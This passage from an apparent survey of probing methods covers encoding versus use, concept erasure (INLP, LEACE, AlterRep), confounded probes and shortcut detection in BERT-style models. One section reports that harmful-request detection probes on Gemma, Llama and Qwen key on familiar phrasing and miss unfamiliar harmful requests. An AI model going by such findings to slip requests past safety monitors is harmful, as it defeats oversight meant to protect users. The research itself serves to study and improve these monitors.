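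Mikula and colleagues suggest that the datasets share cues, so a model can do well on new data by relying on the same shortcuts. To test this, they trained RoBERTa-large on other datasets and measured its bias on SQuAD. The model trained on TriviaQA had a larger gap for every cue than the one trained on SQuAD. Only training on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat an existing model, lowered all the gaps that exceeded those of human annotators.

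Prediction bias is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because questions with long answers are harder for people too, and a model can narrow the gap by doing worse on the easy group. But the results make it unsafe to infer reduced reliance from accuracy on an arbitrary shifted dataset. This is less of a problem for HANS, because the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer on half of its pairs. It is more of a problem for the hard sets that Mendelson and Belinkov used for negation, which come from the same datasets as the training examples and may share other cues with them.

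## A feature can be encoded without being used

A probe measures what a model's vectors contain, but the model's answer also depends on what the later layers do with them. This may partly explain why Mendelson and Belinkov could read word overlap so easily from debiased models that relied on it less.

A fine-tuned model consists of an encoder h, which turns the input x into a vector, and a classifier c, which turns the vector into a label. A feature is *encoded* in h(x) if a given family of probes can extract usable information about it from the vector. The model *uses* the feature if changing only the vector's information about it would change c's output. Encoding depends only on h and the data, while use also depends on c.

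In a minimal example, the vector has two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for entailment and −1 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 1 for full word overlap and −1 otherwise. Two models share this encoder, and each answers "entailment" when its score is positive.

| Kind of pair | Vector | Model A: 3h₁ + 0h₂ | Model B: h₁ + 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| s-only | (−1, 1) | −3 | 1 (wrong) |
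| t-only | (1, −1) | 3 | −1 (wrong) |
| neither | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |

A linear probe can recover overlap perfectly from these vectors. Model A gives overlap a weight of zero and gets every pair right, while model B predicts according to overlap whenever the two features conflict. Since the vectors are the same, any probe gives the same accuracy and the same description length for both models.

### Features that the task does not need

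Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for the same gap in trained networks. They kept only the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a model classify the pairs. They built similar sets in which every subject is singular (102,452 pairs) or every object is singular (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same networks on random MNLI samples of equal size.

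The networks predated BERT. One added up the word vectors of a sentence, and the others were bidirectional LSTMs, which read the sentence in both directions. After the networks had trained on inference, a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units predicted tense or number from their sentence vectors. The probe's training and test sentences had different key words, so it could not succeed by memorising those words. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, where guessing would give 50%.

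| Property | Pre-trained word vectors: property varies | Property constant | Random word vectors: property varies | Property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant hardly affected the probe's accuracy, which dropped by at most 2.6 points in any of the four networks. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, since accuracy fell sharply when the networks started from random ones. BERT gets far more from pre-training than a table of word vectors provides, so it probably carries more leftover information into fine-tuning, but Ravichander and colleagues did not test it.

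They also tried an artificial task, in which one string "entails" another if both begin with the same letter, a or b. When they inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance, even though the c was noise and storing it couldn't help with the task. Networks with smaller vectors stored less information about the c and did the main task equally well.

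These experiments show that a network can encode a property it does not need, but they do not quite show that the network ignores it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer if a sentence were put in the present tense, and the study did not test this because its test pairs were all in the past tense too. The rules used to sort sentences by tense and number were also imperfect, agreeing with the probing dataset's labels only 88% to 89% of the time. Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing that feature and checking whether the model's output changes.

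### Erasing a feature

*Concept removal* edits a model's vectors so that a probe can no longer predict a chosen feature from them. If the model's answers then change, the model may have been using the feature. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes features with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which has four steps.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the vectors.
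2. Delete the direction that the probe relies on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, each vector h becomes h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and delete its direction as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common value.

In the example above, the first probe for overlap finds h₂, and the second step sets it to zero. Model A's scores stay the same. Model B's score becomes h₁, which gives the right answer for all four pairs.

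INLP usually takes many rounds to remove a feature from real vectors. Each round deletes all of the probe's directions, one for each value of the feature. Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds to remove 41 grammatical relations from BERT, deleting 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that linearly erases a feature in one step. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if the vectors have the same mean for every value of the feature. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on the examples with one value is at least its loss at their mean vector. If all the means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so constantly guessing that output does at least as well. If the means differ, a linear predictor can get a lower cross-entropy than a constant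 guess by giving some weight to the difference.

To make the means equal, LEACE replaces each vector x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that covary with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part of the vector that carries linear information about the feature, and LEACE subtracts it. Of all the linear edits that equalise the means, this one changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. It deletes at most K − 1 directions. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, that came to 17 directions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left a probe doing better than the most common tag.

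### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues removed six features from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT could still predict the words of a sentence. In the main experiment BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

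| Feature removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
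| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are a clear case of encoding without use. A probe could read them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common value, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without them. But deleting them from the middle layers did some harm when BERT had to predict hidden words.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a feature's importance for the task. In their figures, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction from deleting the feature is −0.09. However, the loss always increases with the number of directions deleted. Counting only the loss beyond that of the random control raises the correlation with probe accuracy to 0.58. Both correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only six features. The paper gives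 sound evidence that a readable feature can go unused, but it can't establish how closely probe accuracy and use are related in general.

Another control tested whether INLP had deleted more than the chosen feature. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of the deleted feature and retrained the final word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to about its original level or higher for every feature except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. Removing that feature had meant deleting 738 of 768 dimensions, which evidently destroyed other information too.

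After removal, BERT often made the errors that a loss of grammar should cause. With the words hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the features. Besides INLP and LEACE, they used *mean projection*. For each value of the feature, this method deletes the direction from the mean of the examples without that value to the mean of the examples with it. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the feature, followed by accuracy after instead deleting the same number of random directions.

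| Feature removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than removing the feature in two of the three cases, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence that BERT used those two features. The gentler methods show an effect in every case, but a much smaller one. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points in the original experiment and by 7 with LEACE. Most of the drop that Elazar and colleagues measured for this feature probably came from the number of directions deleted.

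The control for the gentler methods is also easier to beat. Deleting 12 to 45 random directions out of 768 barely affects BERT, so nearly any edit with a noticeable effect will do more harm. A stricter control would delete a different feature that is just as easy to decode but should be irrelevant to the task.

The layer where a feature matters can also differ from the layers where a probe can read it. Probes read coarse parts of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer of BERT when the words are visible, but removing them did the most harm, 41 points, in layer 11 of 12. *LEACE* repeated this test and found the largest effect in layer 11 with its own method and in layer 6 with INLP.

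### Flipping a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting a feature usually lets us predict only that the model will get worse. Changing the feature to its opposite allows a more specific prediction. In the example with two models, one pair has both entailment and overlap, (1, 1). Deleting overlap lowers model B's score from 3 to 1, so it still answers "entailment". Flipping overlap lowers the score to −1, which changes the answer. Model A's answer stays the same in both cases.

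*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called AlterRep. It splits each vector into the part along the directions that INLP finds and the rest, which it leaves unchanged. Along each direction, it reverses the sign of the vector's component if the probe predicts the unwanted value. It then multiplies all the components along these directions by a constant, 4 in the main experiments. All the original probes then predict the wanted value.

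They applied it to relative clauses in BERT. In "The skater the officers love [is/are] happy", the verb must agree with "skater", because "the officers love" is a relative clause and the missing verb lies outside it. If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, a vector that wrongly encodes the verb as inside the clause should make BERT more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

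Editing the representations changed BERT's verb predictions only in the middle layers. BERT originally gave the wrong verb a probability of 8%, which rose by up to 14 percentage points when an edit in layer 7 placed the verb inside the relative clause. An edit that placed the verb outside the clause lowered this probability by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 on sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. The edits had little effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, as expected if they altered only the encoding of the clause boundary. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern.

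Probes could read the clause boundary from all of BERT's layers, including those where flipping it had no clear effect. This is better evidence of encoding without use than a fall in general accuracy, because side effects of the edit are unlikely to push BERT towards one particular wrong verb in only the sentences where grammar predicts it. The directions used for the flip also partly carried over from one type of relative clause to another. To keep noun number out of the edit, Ravfogel and colleagues found these directions using only past-tense verbs, which mostly have the same form in the singular and plural.

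### What the edits leave behind

An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because later layers may rebuild the feature. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When they removed them from a higher layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. They did not edit special tokens such as CLS, so later layers could also use those tokens.

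*LEACE* answers this with *concept scrubbing*, which erases the feature at every layer. It edits the first layer's vectors, runs them through the next layer, fits a new edit to the output, and repeats this through the last layer. The paper scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of generative language models. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletion left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, and the paper attributes the extra increase to collateral damage.

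Even LEACE may do some of this damage when it edits every layer. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had a loss of 3.20 bits after scrubbing, compared with 2.66 for a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still beat that baseline, since it could use the topic of the text.

All these methods remove only linear information. Suppose a number in the vector is 2 or −2 when a feature is present and 1 or −1 when it is absent, each equally often. The mean is zero in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a network with one hidden layer can compute the number's absolute value and recover the feature perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can reliably prevent every non-linear classifier from recovering a feature without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

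*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help predict a feature even when its mean is the same with and without the feature. Suppose the score is 1, 1, 1 and −3 on four examples with the feature, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 on four examples without it. Both means are zero, but guessing "present" whenever the score is positive, and "absent" otherwise, is right three times in four.

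A classifier retrained after a feature is erased can exploit the information that remains. *LEACE* trained a linear classifier to predict occupations from BERT's CLS vectors for short biographies, then erased gender from the vectors. The gap in how often the classifier correctly classified women and men in the same occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting it on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158. Making the overall mean vectors for women and men equal does not make them equal within each occupation.

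The most troubling result comes from natural language inference models. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses sentence pairs that differ in one noun phrase. For example, "some dogs barked" entails "some animals barked", but "no dogs barked" doesn't entail "no animals barked". A model that solves this task properly has to use the two features that determine the label: whether the second noun phrase is more general than the first, more specific or unrelated, and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of entailment.

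They applied INLP to the final CLS vector of several fine-tuned models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two versions of RoBERTa-large that do well on the task.

| Information removed | Model fine-tuned on MNLI, then HELP | Model with "double fine-tuning" |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Direction of the context | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Both features together | +0.3 | −1.7 |
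| The entailment label itself | −1.6 | −16.5 |

(HELP is a training set for this kind of inference.) The last row gives a reason not to conclude from the first three that both models ignore the features that determine the answer. After INLP was used to remove the label from the first model's vectors, a linear probe could predict the label with only 41% accuracy, but the model's own classifier still got 78% of the pairs right from the same edited vectors. The vectors therefore still contained the label in a form that the classifier could use and the linear probes could not. RoBERTa's usual classification head has a hidden layer, which would allow this.

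Rozanova and colleagues think that INLP deletes too few directions to matter when a feature has only two or three values and the vectors are large. They propose keeping only the directions that the probes found, and report that this gives results closer to what the logic of the task predicts. When removing a feature has no effect, researchers need to check that the model's own classifier, and not just a linear probe, has lost access to it. Word overlap also has only two values, so a test for it would face the same problem.

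### Scoring the edits

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, devised a way to measure how well such edits work. They tested it on subject–verb agreement in BERT, with sentences like "the boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door". The edit should change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the nearby noun ("keys").

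They trained separate *validation probes* for the two features, on data in which the features are independent, and ran them on the edited vectors. *Completeness* measures how close the probe's probabilities for the subject's number come to the intended ones. The probe should give plural a probability of 1 if the edit flips singular to plural, and give each value 0.5 if the edit deletes number. *Selectivity* measures how little the probe's probabilities for the other noun change. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.) Both scores run from 0 to 1, and *reliability* is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

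The table gives each method's scores on BERT's last layer at that method's most reliable setting. RLACE is a removal method that searches for the smallest set of directions to delete. The gradient methods adjust the vector to change a non-linear probe's prediction.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, flips | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
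| Gradient methods (three) | non-linear, flip | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | linear, deletes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, deletes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures in every layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this trade-off for causal probing in general, where a more powerful edit may remove a feature more thoroughly but also do more damage elsewhere. More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep cut BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most settings.

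The difference between AlterRep and INLP is surprising because both use the same probe directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion produces vectors that match no possible sentence. A vector changed from singular to plural corresponds to a sentence about boys, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were not trained on such vectors, so their output on them may mean little. Similarly, how BERT's later layers process an impossible vector may not be evidence of how they process real ones.

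The low completeness of the removal methods could also come from how the score works. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 0.83. The score doesn't depend on whether that value was the right one. A probe that became confidently wrong half the time would have lost all the information, but the removal would still count as incomplete. The results are a good reason to prefer flipping to deletion, but weaker evidence that deletion leaves the feature in place. They cover one model and two features, and do not include LEACE.

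### A test for lexical overlap

These methods could directly test whether a fine-tuned inference model uses the overlap that a probe detects in it. The best starting point would be a set of BERT models from repeated fine-tuning runs on MNLI. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that such models can score almost the same on ordinary test data but from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. If overlap is responsible for this difference, editing it should affect the models near 5% more than those near 55%.

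The researcher would find the overlap directions using equal numbers of "both", "neither", s-only and t-only pairs. Otherwise the edit might remove some information about entailment along with overlap. The researcher would then flip overlap in the model's vectors and check three predictions. When the edit marks overlap as absent, the probability of "entailment" should fall on s-only pairs such as the one about the lawyer and the judge. It should also fall on true entailments with overlap, since a model that relies on overlap gets those right partly because of the overlap. When the edit marks overlap as present in an unrelated pair of sentences, the probability of "entailment" should rise.

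Validation probes would have to confirm that the edit flipped the overlap feature and preserved the information about who followed whom. A good control would be to flip an irrelevant feature that is equally easy to decode, such as tense. The test should also include non-entailed MNLI pairs with high overlap, since unfamiliar grammar may cause some of the errors on HANS.

The edit would need to cover several layers, because by the last layer BERT may already have turned overlap into a high score for entailment. Flipping the remaining overlap feature there would then leave the answer unchanged, even if overlap had determined it.

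Running the same test on debiased models would help explain why overlap is so easy to read from them. If they keep overlap only as a by-product of comparing the two sentences, flipping it should hardly affect their answers. If they have learned to discount it, marking overlap as absent should make them *more* likely to answer "entailment".

For the target feature, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a companion experiment that swaps the agent and the patient in an inference model's vectors and measures the effect on HANS. A model that uses semantic roles should then treat "the lawyer followed the judge" as if the judge had followed the lawyer.

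A brief search found no published study that edits the representation of lexical overlap inside a fine-tuned natural language inference model. The closest experiment, by Rozanova and colleagues, concerns other features, and its removal method largely failed. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewritten sentence pairs are evidence that BERT relies on overlap, but they do not show that its answers depend on the information a probe reads from its vectors.

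## Whether the probe has read the feature it is named for

Editing a model's representation of word overlap requires a probe, or at least labelled examples, to locate overlap in the vectors. But a probe is a classifier, so it can learn a *confounder*, a cue that happens to correlate with its labels, just as BERT learned to use word overlap.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for negation on data in which negated sentences tend to be longer. If 80% of the sentences are either long and negated or short and not negated, a probe that uses only length is right 80% of the time. The researcher could then report that a model encodes negation when its vectors encode only length.

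### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

One might expect this to happen only when the named feature is hard to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear probe can also use a correlated feature when the named one is enough for perfect accuracy. They assume the following:

1. The vectors are frozen and centred on zero, and they keep the two features in separate numbers.
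2. A linear probe can predict the named feature without error from that feature's own numbers.
3. Training finds the boundary with the largest *margin*, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Ordinary cross-entropy training approaches this boundary if a linear probe can separate the data and training continues long enough.
4. Take a probe that uses only the named feature. Among the examples nearest to its boundary, the other feature also predicts the label.

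The first two premises make probing as easy as possible, since real vectors rarely separate features so neatly. The fourth premise applies only to the nearest examples, so the two features don't have to be correlated across the whole dataset.

For example, let each vector have two numbers, n for negation and l for length. The table compares a probe that uses only n with one that uses 2n + l.

| Sentence | n | l | Distance from boundary, n only | Distance from boundary, 2n + l |
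|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Not negated, short | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Negated, short | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Not negated, long | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1.34 |

Both probes classify every sentence correctly, but training ends up at the second because its margin is 1.34 instead of 1. This happens even though the set contains one sentence of each kind and length does not predict negation overall, because the two sentences nearest the first probe's boundary are the ones where length and negation agree. On a short sentence with weak negation, such as n = 0.4 and l = −1, the second probe gives a score of −0.2 and misclassifies the sentence.

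The general proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the other feature. If the tilt is an angle θ, an example at distance d from the boundary moves to

d cos θ + g sin θ

where g measures how strongly the other feature points to the correct label. For the nearest examples, g is positive by the fourth premise. When θ is small, the first term loses about dθ²/2 and the second gains about gθ, so the gain is larger. Examples further away may move closer to the boundary, but they have room to spare. A small enough tilt therefore always increases the margin, and the clean probe is never the one that training finds.

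Kumar and colleagues also show that the fourth premise is necessary when the named feature is a single number, as in the table. One short negated sentence with n = 1 would remove the tilt, so whether a probe is clean can depend on a few examples near its boundary.

### What follows for concept removal

If the probe's direction is tilted, deleting it removes a mixture of features instead of only the one the probe is named for. Suppose the second number, m, now stands for contradiction, which often accompanies negation in NLI datasets, and a model ignores negation and answers "contradiction" whenever m is positive. INLP, the method that repeatedly deletes a probe's direction, would delete the direction of 2n + m. The second number then becomes 0.8m − 0.4n, so the model's answer depends on negation. For a contradiction with strong negation, such as n = 3 and m = 1, the second number falls from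 1 to −0.4 and the model stops answering "contradiction". A second round deletes the only remaining direction and leaves every vector at zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round of INLP damages the task's features in this way, that later rounds cannot repair the damage, and that enough rounds can erase everything. In amnesic probing, a drop in accuracy after a feature is removed counts as evidence that the model used the feature, but this damage lowers accuracy even when the model ignored it. LEACE, which came out a year later, trains no probe but has a related weakness. It removes whatever differs on average between examples with and without the feature. If contradictions are more common among negated pairs, removing the average difference for negation also removes some information about contradiction.

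The experiments started from models that had little reason to use the feature. For MNLI, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to separate contradictions from other pairs, using only examples without the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They then applied INLP to remove negation, using probing sets that differed in κ, the share of examples on which the task label and the feature agree. κ is 0.5 when the two are uncorrelated and 1 when they always agree. Removing negation should have left the model's accuracy unchanged.

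| Data | Task | Feature to remove | Accuracy after many rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Contradiction or not | Negation words | 50% (guessing), except at κ = 0.5 |
| Tweets | Does it mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |
| Tweets | Positive or negative | Author's race | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |
| Artificial text | Does it contain number words? | Sentence length | 50% at every κ |

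Stopping INLP when accuracy on the main task starts to fall, as researchers often do, doesn't solve the problem. On the artificial text with a κ of 0.8, accuracy fell in the seventh round. By then, the attempt to remove length had increased the model's reliance on it. Changing a sentence's length shifted the model's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

*Adversarial removal* trains the encoder so that a probe fails while the main classifier succeeds. It reduced reliance on negation on MNLI but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference on the other three datasets. The probe's accuracy on MNLI fell only to about κ. A probe could reach κ even if negation were gone, because it can guess negation with that accuracy from a model that still encodes contradiction. But it could also reach κ if negation remained, so researchers can't use this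 accuracy to check whether removal worked.

The experiments with real text do not test the proof closely. Each probe on RoBERTa's vectors was trained for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, far short of the long training in the third premise. A probe trained so briefly mostly follows whichever feature changes the vectors most, which is probably contradiction after fine-tuning for it. The starting models were trained without negation words so that they would have no reason to use them, but they may respond to them anyway. Kumar and colleagues could check for this only on the artificial text, where they could change the feature. The practical warning still holds, because a probe that follows contradiction is no better a guide to negation when its training is brief.

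### A score for probes and classifiers

To measure how far a classifier depends on a correlated feature, Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score*. It uses the minority of examples on which the correlation fails. For negation and contradiction, these are contradictions without negation and negated pairs that are not contradictions. The score compares a classifier f with a clean one:

ψ(f) = |1 − accuracy of f on the minority / accuracy of the clean classifier on the minority|

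If f gets 60% of the minority examples right and the clean classifier gets 80%, the score is 0.25. The clean classifier is trained on examples in which the spurious feature has a constant value. For a probe, the two labels swap roles, so a clean probe for negation is trained on pairs that are all contradictions or all non-contradictions.

In a model fine-tuned without negation words, the negation probe was about 50% accurate at κ = 0.5, as it should be if the feature is absent. As κ rose, so did the probe's accuracy and its spuriousness score. In an ordinary probing study, the higher accuracy would look like better evidence that the model encodes negation.

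On the artificial text, the score agreed well with a direct test that changed sentence length and measured the effect on the model's output. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise, though the p-values suggest that each is based on only about six points. On real data, a classifier fine-tuned without negated examples may do badly on the negated half of the minority simply because its fine-tuning data included no such examples. The ratio would then understate how much f relies on negation.

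### Probes that fail on new data

Two recent studies of newer models show that confounders easily get into ordinary probing datasets. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well a learner writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, and seven embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

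When the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays, the probes averaged 0.587. When the researchers left one collection out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 0.379, a drop of 35%, although the paper gives 37.9%. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

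Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes relied on properties of the collections, such as language and topic. The data make this plausible. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at two neighbouring levels, A2 and B1, so a probe that recognised Italian could nearly always get close to the right rating without assessing the writing. But Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan did not test language and topic separately. Five of the seven languages have only one collection each, so leaving that collection out of training also removes the language. The collections also use different rating methods, and a single collection often covers a narrow range of levels, which tends to lower kappa even when the errors are no larger. Some of the drop may therefore have causes other than confounders in the probe.

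In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) identified more precisely what their probes had learned. These probes use the final hidden state of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful from harmless requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on test data from the same sources as the training data. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored over 95% in most cases.

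Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes responded to harm or to phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in requests but keep the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing as well. The table shows accuracy in percent for probes trained with ordinary instructions as the harmless class.

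| Model | Source of requests | Ordinary test | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

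When the phrasing was unchanged, the probes labelled most of the harmless requests as harmful, getting only 8% to 37% right across all the combinations tested. They also responded to individual words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The recovery on the paraphrased prompts in the last column is no evidence that the probes recognise harmless content. Every prompt in that test is harmless, so a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would score 100%. The probes tended to do this, missing most of the harmful requests from sources they had not been trained on, which fits the explanation that they detect familiar phrasing. The results also do not show that the models lack a representation of harm, because the training data let the probes succeed without one and they learned an easier cue.

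### Balancing, shifted tests and conditioning

The most direct remedy is to balance the probing set so that the confounder is equally common with and without the named feature. In the experiments on negation, this lowered the probe's accuracy to 50% when the feature was absent. Balancing only how often the feature occurs is not enough. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their probing set for overlap this way, but overlap was still correlated with entailment. They also probed each label separately, which removes this confounder because the label no longer varies.

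A fully trained probe used length even though the four sentences in the table of distances were perfectly balanced. A strongly regularised probe would not have done so, because it follows the difference between the two classes' average vectors, and both classes had the same average length. Combining balanced data with a strongly regularised probe is therefore safer than using either alone. The much longer training of the probes on the artificial text may also explain why INLP at κ = 0.5 destroyed the task's features there but not on MNLI.

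Balancing also uses up data quickly. MNLI has 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, so a set balanced for both overlap and entailment can have at most 1,044 pairs, with 261 in each of four cells. Three binary confounders and a binary feature require 16 cells. Some cells may be impossible to fill. For example, grammatical uses of "ever" always need a word like "no" nearby, so there are no grammatical examples without one.

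Testing on shifted data doesn't require balanced training data. The researcher trains the probe as usual, then tests it on data where the confounder is no longer correlated with the feature, such as short negated sentences. This can reveal that a probe relies on the confounder, but it doesn't fix the probe. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that leaving out a collection penalises reliance on topic at test time without removing the correlation from the training data. A good result can also mislead if the new data share the confounder, as Mikula and colleagues found for question-answering datasets.

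A third option is to condition on the confounder. Conditional probing does this by giving the confounder to both probes being compared. Suppose half the sentences are negated, and 80% of the negated sentences are long while 80% of the others are short. Length alone then reduces the uncertainty about negation from 1 bit to 0.72. If a probe given both length and the model's vectors has a loss of 0.10 bits, the vectors add 0.62 bits beyond length. Without conditioning, the researcher might have credited the vectors with 0.90 bits.

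The correction depends on measuring the confounder accurately. If the probe receives the number of words but the vectors encode the number of clauses, researchers may mistake information about clauses for information about negation. If length predicted negation perfectly in the data, the conditional information would be zero whether or not the model encoded negation. All three remedies also require the researcher to know what the confounder is.

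### Cues that nobody has named

To train a probe, a researcher must first identify the spurious feature and have labels for it, so a model may rely on a cue that no probe has tested for. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, look for signs of shortcuts in how a network's neurons behave, without specifying the cue. Their method needs only unlabelled examples similar to the training data.

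Bansal and colleagues sort each neuron's activations into bins and compute the neuron's entropy, which measures how much its activation varies between examples. They also compute the mutual information between pairs of neurons, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. If every neuron followed the same yes-or-no cue, present in half the examples, each would have an entropy of 1 bit and each pair would have 1 bit of mutual information. Neurons that responded to different properties would have higher entropy and lower mutual information. They therefore expect models that rely on shortcuts to show low entropy and high mutual information, and models that memorise individual examples to show the opposite.

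They tested this on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film reviews in which adjectives such as "good" and "awful" agreed with the label in a chosen share of the training data. As that share rose, accuracy on reviews without the correlation fell. Entropy in the last two layers also fell, most sharply when the adjectives always agreed with the label, and mutual information between neurons rose. Earlier layers changed little. Image networks trained on digits with a colour cue, and on animals photographed in typical settings, showed similar differences.

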